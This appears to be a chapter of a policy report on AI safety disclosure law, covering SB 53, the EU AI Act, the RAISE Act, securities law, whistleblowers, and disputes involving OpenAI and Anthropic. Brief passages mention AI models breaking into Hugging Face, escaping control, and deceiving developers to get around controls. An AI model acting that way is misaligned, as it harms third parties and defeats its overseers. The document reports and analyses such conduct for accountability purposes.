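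Late incident reports are harder to spot than late system cards, because everybody can see when a model launches. OpenAI did not disclose incidents from June 2026 until September, at least two months later. Anthropic closed the gap in its contractors' biology filters in April and disclosed it in August. Companies need some time to establish what happened, warn anyone affected and fix the fault, and an early account may be wrong or help an attacker. These reasons justify delaying a full explanation more than they justify months of silence. A company could quickly announce that an incident had occurred and give the details later.

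### Staff as a source

Employees often know about a problem long before the public does, but they risk their jobs if they discuss it outside the company. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that, according to OpenAI, an investigation had found that the three researchers broke the company's policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

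The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something that the rules forbid. To decide between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what their instructions were, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke the same rules. OpenAI does not seem to object to METR in general. Less than two weeks after the announcement, METR published the results of the three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which one of its own employees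 had helped to run. OpenAI could still have punished the researchers for an unplanned conversation with an evaluator, even if it welcomed this arranged test.

The dismissals could make staff less open with outside evaluators even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to say as little as possible. An outside review would then be less reliable, and its readers would have no way of noticing.

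Private interviews could help, and METR proposed in October that developers allow them. It had tried the method at Anthropic in 2025 to check the company's answers to its checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR asked to interview people who had not seen the company's answers, so that they could not repeat them. It had managed to interview only one person by the time it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one willing employee's answers are weak evidence of what others might have said.

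## What must companies disclose by law, and what happens if it is false?

Two sets of AI disclosure rules are in force in December 2026. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the largest models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that sells shares in the United States must also obey securities law, which is much older and in some ways stricter.

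Congress has not passed a general federal law. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's draft, which would override some state laws, as one of several competing proposals. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, but California has continued to implement its law.

### California's SB 53

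The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", meaning one whose training uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

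A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and manages the risks of internal use. The company writes its own thresholds but must then comply with them. It may change the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

When the company deploys a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Because the law requires only summaries, a company can comply without giving the details that the STREAM standard recommends, and outsiders may be unable to check its conclusion. A company can also comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part. A July 2025 draft would have required audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them,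 according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

The rules for internal use are much weaker. A company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summary is confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so a company that keeps a model entirely to itself does not have to publish a report on it.

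A company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years, which is useful if a dispute arises later. But leaving a test out of a summary is not a redaction, so the company doesn't have to tell readers that the test exists.

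SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban covers statements outside official reports, so an executive's social media post could break it. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim would not qualify.

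Only California's Attorney General can sue over these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be liable. Smaller frontier developers must also avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made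 the report.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. An engineer who happened to see a worrying result might not qualify. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which other employees can use to report violations. SB 53's protections do not extend to disclosures made to the press or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

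### Models and incidents outside SB 53

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that better algorithms could produce riskier models with less than 10²⁶ operations. This has already happened. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* says Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. If Anthropic's totals include both, California law does not require a safety report for most of its 2026 models, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not cover them either.

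Anthropic publishes system cards whether or not the law requires them. Since June it has recommended a cut-off of 10²⁵ computing operations, which it expects would affect it more than most rivals. Companies usually keep their computing totals secret, so outsiders can rarely tell which models California's law covers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definition of those models, taking into account whether outsiders could check that a model meets it.

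SB 53's incident rules have a separate gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic blames the law's computing cut-off, but a lower cut-off might not have been enough, because most of the law's definitions of an incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which doesn't obviously include a break-in at another company.

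In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's general approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices while government checks their claims. They argue that this approach can produce evidence for better rules later, but that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the model without the safeguards the framework required against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research.

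Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the same documents and replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

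Even on OpenAI's reading, the release depended on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Those rankings give reason to doubt OpenAI's claim, but they don't prove that the newer model had long-range autonomy in the sense OpenAI meant.

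The good-faith exception may help OpenAI less than it first appears, because it covers statements, not failures to follow the framework. OpenAI would do better to argue that, properly read, the framework was never broken. Stelling and colleagues had noted that the law is unclear on what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. OpenAI could also have avoided much of the dispute by amending the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

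The published evidence shows a real dispute over wording but doesn't establish a violation. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The EU's confidential model report

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's cut-off. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

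Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time they put the model on the European market, though a company acting in good faith can submit an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the report, companies must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that conclusion. They must also describe the tests, results and safeguards, and include samples of the model's answers. This information is close to what Reed and colleagues found missing from public reports in 2025. Companies must update the report when they have reason to think the case for accepting the risks has weakened, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models.

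The public sees much less of it, because companies have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. A European official may therefore be able to check a claim that an outside researcher can't.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The company can choose its evaluators, so the rule doesn't fully guarantee their independence.

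Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and access to a model for testing, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are far stronger than California's, but they apply mainly to models on the European market. It is much less certain whether they cover a model used only inside an American laboratory.

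### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes Illinois's law as the first to require third-party audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so these laws may affect what companies disclose to people in other states.

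### Safety statements to investors

American securities law is not about safety. It forbids a company to mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an event that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that importance depends on both its probability and its size:

expected effect = P(event) × size of the effect

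Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 2% chance of crossing a safety threshold that would halve its value, perhaps because a government would then shut down its best model. The expected loss is 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion. Courts don't apply this calculation mechanically, but it shows why an unlikely danger can still be material. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows that a shutdown is a real risk.

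Investors can sue over false or misleading statements under two main rules. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement, the document a company files to sell shares, and does not require investors to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Rule 10b-5 covers statements made elsewhere, possibly including a system card that investors rely on, but investors must prove that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused their losses. Rule 10b-5 also applies to private share sales, so a developer can be liable before it lists on a stock exchange.

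A company's conclusion that its model is below a threshold is partly an opinion, and a sincere opinion can be wrong without being unlawful. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for that opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Omitting one unfavorable test result might be acceptable, but calling a model safe after most of the relevant tests suggested otherwise would be much riskier.

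Companies also list risks in their filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* notes that Anthropic's prospectus included "existential risks to humanity". Such warnings offer less protection if the event has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept referring investors to warnings that such problems might occur. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue, because calling a risk hypothetical can mislead people when the company knows it has come true. Other courts have been less receptive to this argument.

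An AI company could face the same claim if it warned investors that its safeguards "could fail" while concealing a material failure it already knew about. In August, well before it sold shares, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biology filters, so investors could take that failure into account.

Anthropic's November declaration about its threshold for faster AI progress rested partly on forecasts. Federal law gives many forecasts special protection from private lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. A company about to sell shares therefore has an unusually strong reason to disclose a threshold early. This might help explain why a company would disclose more in a prospectus than in a system card, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how its lawyers weighed this.

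### One false claim under each law

Suppose a large developer releases a model and announces that it is below the company's threshold for helping people make biological weapons, even though its managers know that the company's own tests put the model above that threshold.

| Law | Rule that applies | Who could find out | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk; duty to follow the framework | The Attorney General, probably through a whistleblower | That the model used over 10²⁶ operations and the claim was materially misleading, outside the good-faith exception; or that the company broke its framework |
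| EU AI Act | Duty to assess and reduce risk, with the Code's model report as the usual evidence | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model | That the company broke its duties intentionally or negligently |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Ban on false statements; duty to follow the framework | New York's Attorney General or the new state office | Much the same as in California |
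| Section 11 | Ban on misleading registration statements | Investors, if the claim was in the filing | That the claim was materially misleading; intent is irrelevant |
| Rule 10b-5 | Ban on deceiving investors | Investors or the federal securities regulator | That the company knew or was reckless; investors must also prove that they lost money as a result |

The example is unusually easy because the managers knew and the threshold was clear. In practice, a company may have run ten tests, found that the model exceeded some warning levels, and still concluded from the evidence as a whole that it was below the threshold. A prosecutor would then have to show that this conclusion was unreasonable, or at least misleading, which is much harder if the company never specified which results would put the model over the threshold.

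In most securities class actions, investors cannot demand internal documents until a judge has found their complaint plausible. To get that far, they would need evidence from a leak, an employee or an incident. The AI Office, by contrast, can ask for the test results without first proving that something is wrong. Giving it misleading information in reply to a formal request would be a separate ground for fining the company.

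States can also sue under general consumer-protection law, which doesn't require a catastrophe. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, partly under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings. The state still has to prove these allegations. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, which could total more than SB 53's maximum if a court counts each affected customer as a violation.

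### Exaggerated danger

Legislators wrote the AI laws mainly to stop companies from hiding danger, but SB 53's ban on false statements can apply whether a company understates or overstates the risk. A company that invented test results to make its model seem catastrophically dangerous could violate the ban. The ban would still not cover most exaggeration. OpenAI's worries about GPT-2, for example, fell far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophe.

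Securities law may be the better tool, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also implies that the model is powerful, and investors could pay more for its shares. American regulators already pursue exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024, two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated their use of it. Specific claims would be the easiest to challenge. Investors could try to disprove a claim that a model had found thousands of serious software flaws, but "too dangerous to release" is harder to disprove because it is mostly a judgment about the future.

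Neither American state law nor the EU's rules require a company to justify keeping a model to itself. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it deploys a model to others, including selected partners who use it for their own work. If the company withholds the model from everyone and says only that it is dangerous, the ban on misleading statements may apply, but the company does not have to publish evidence.
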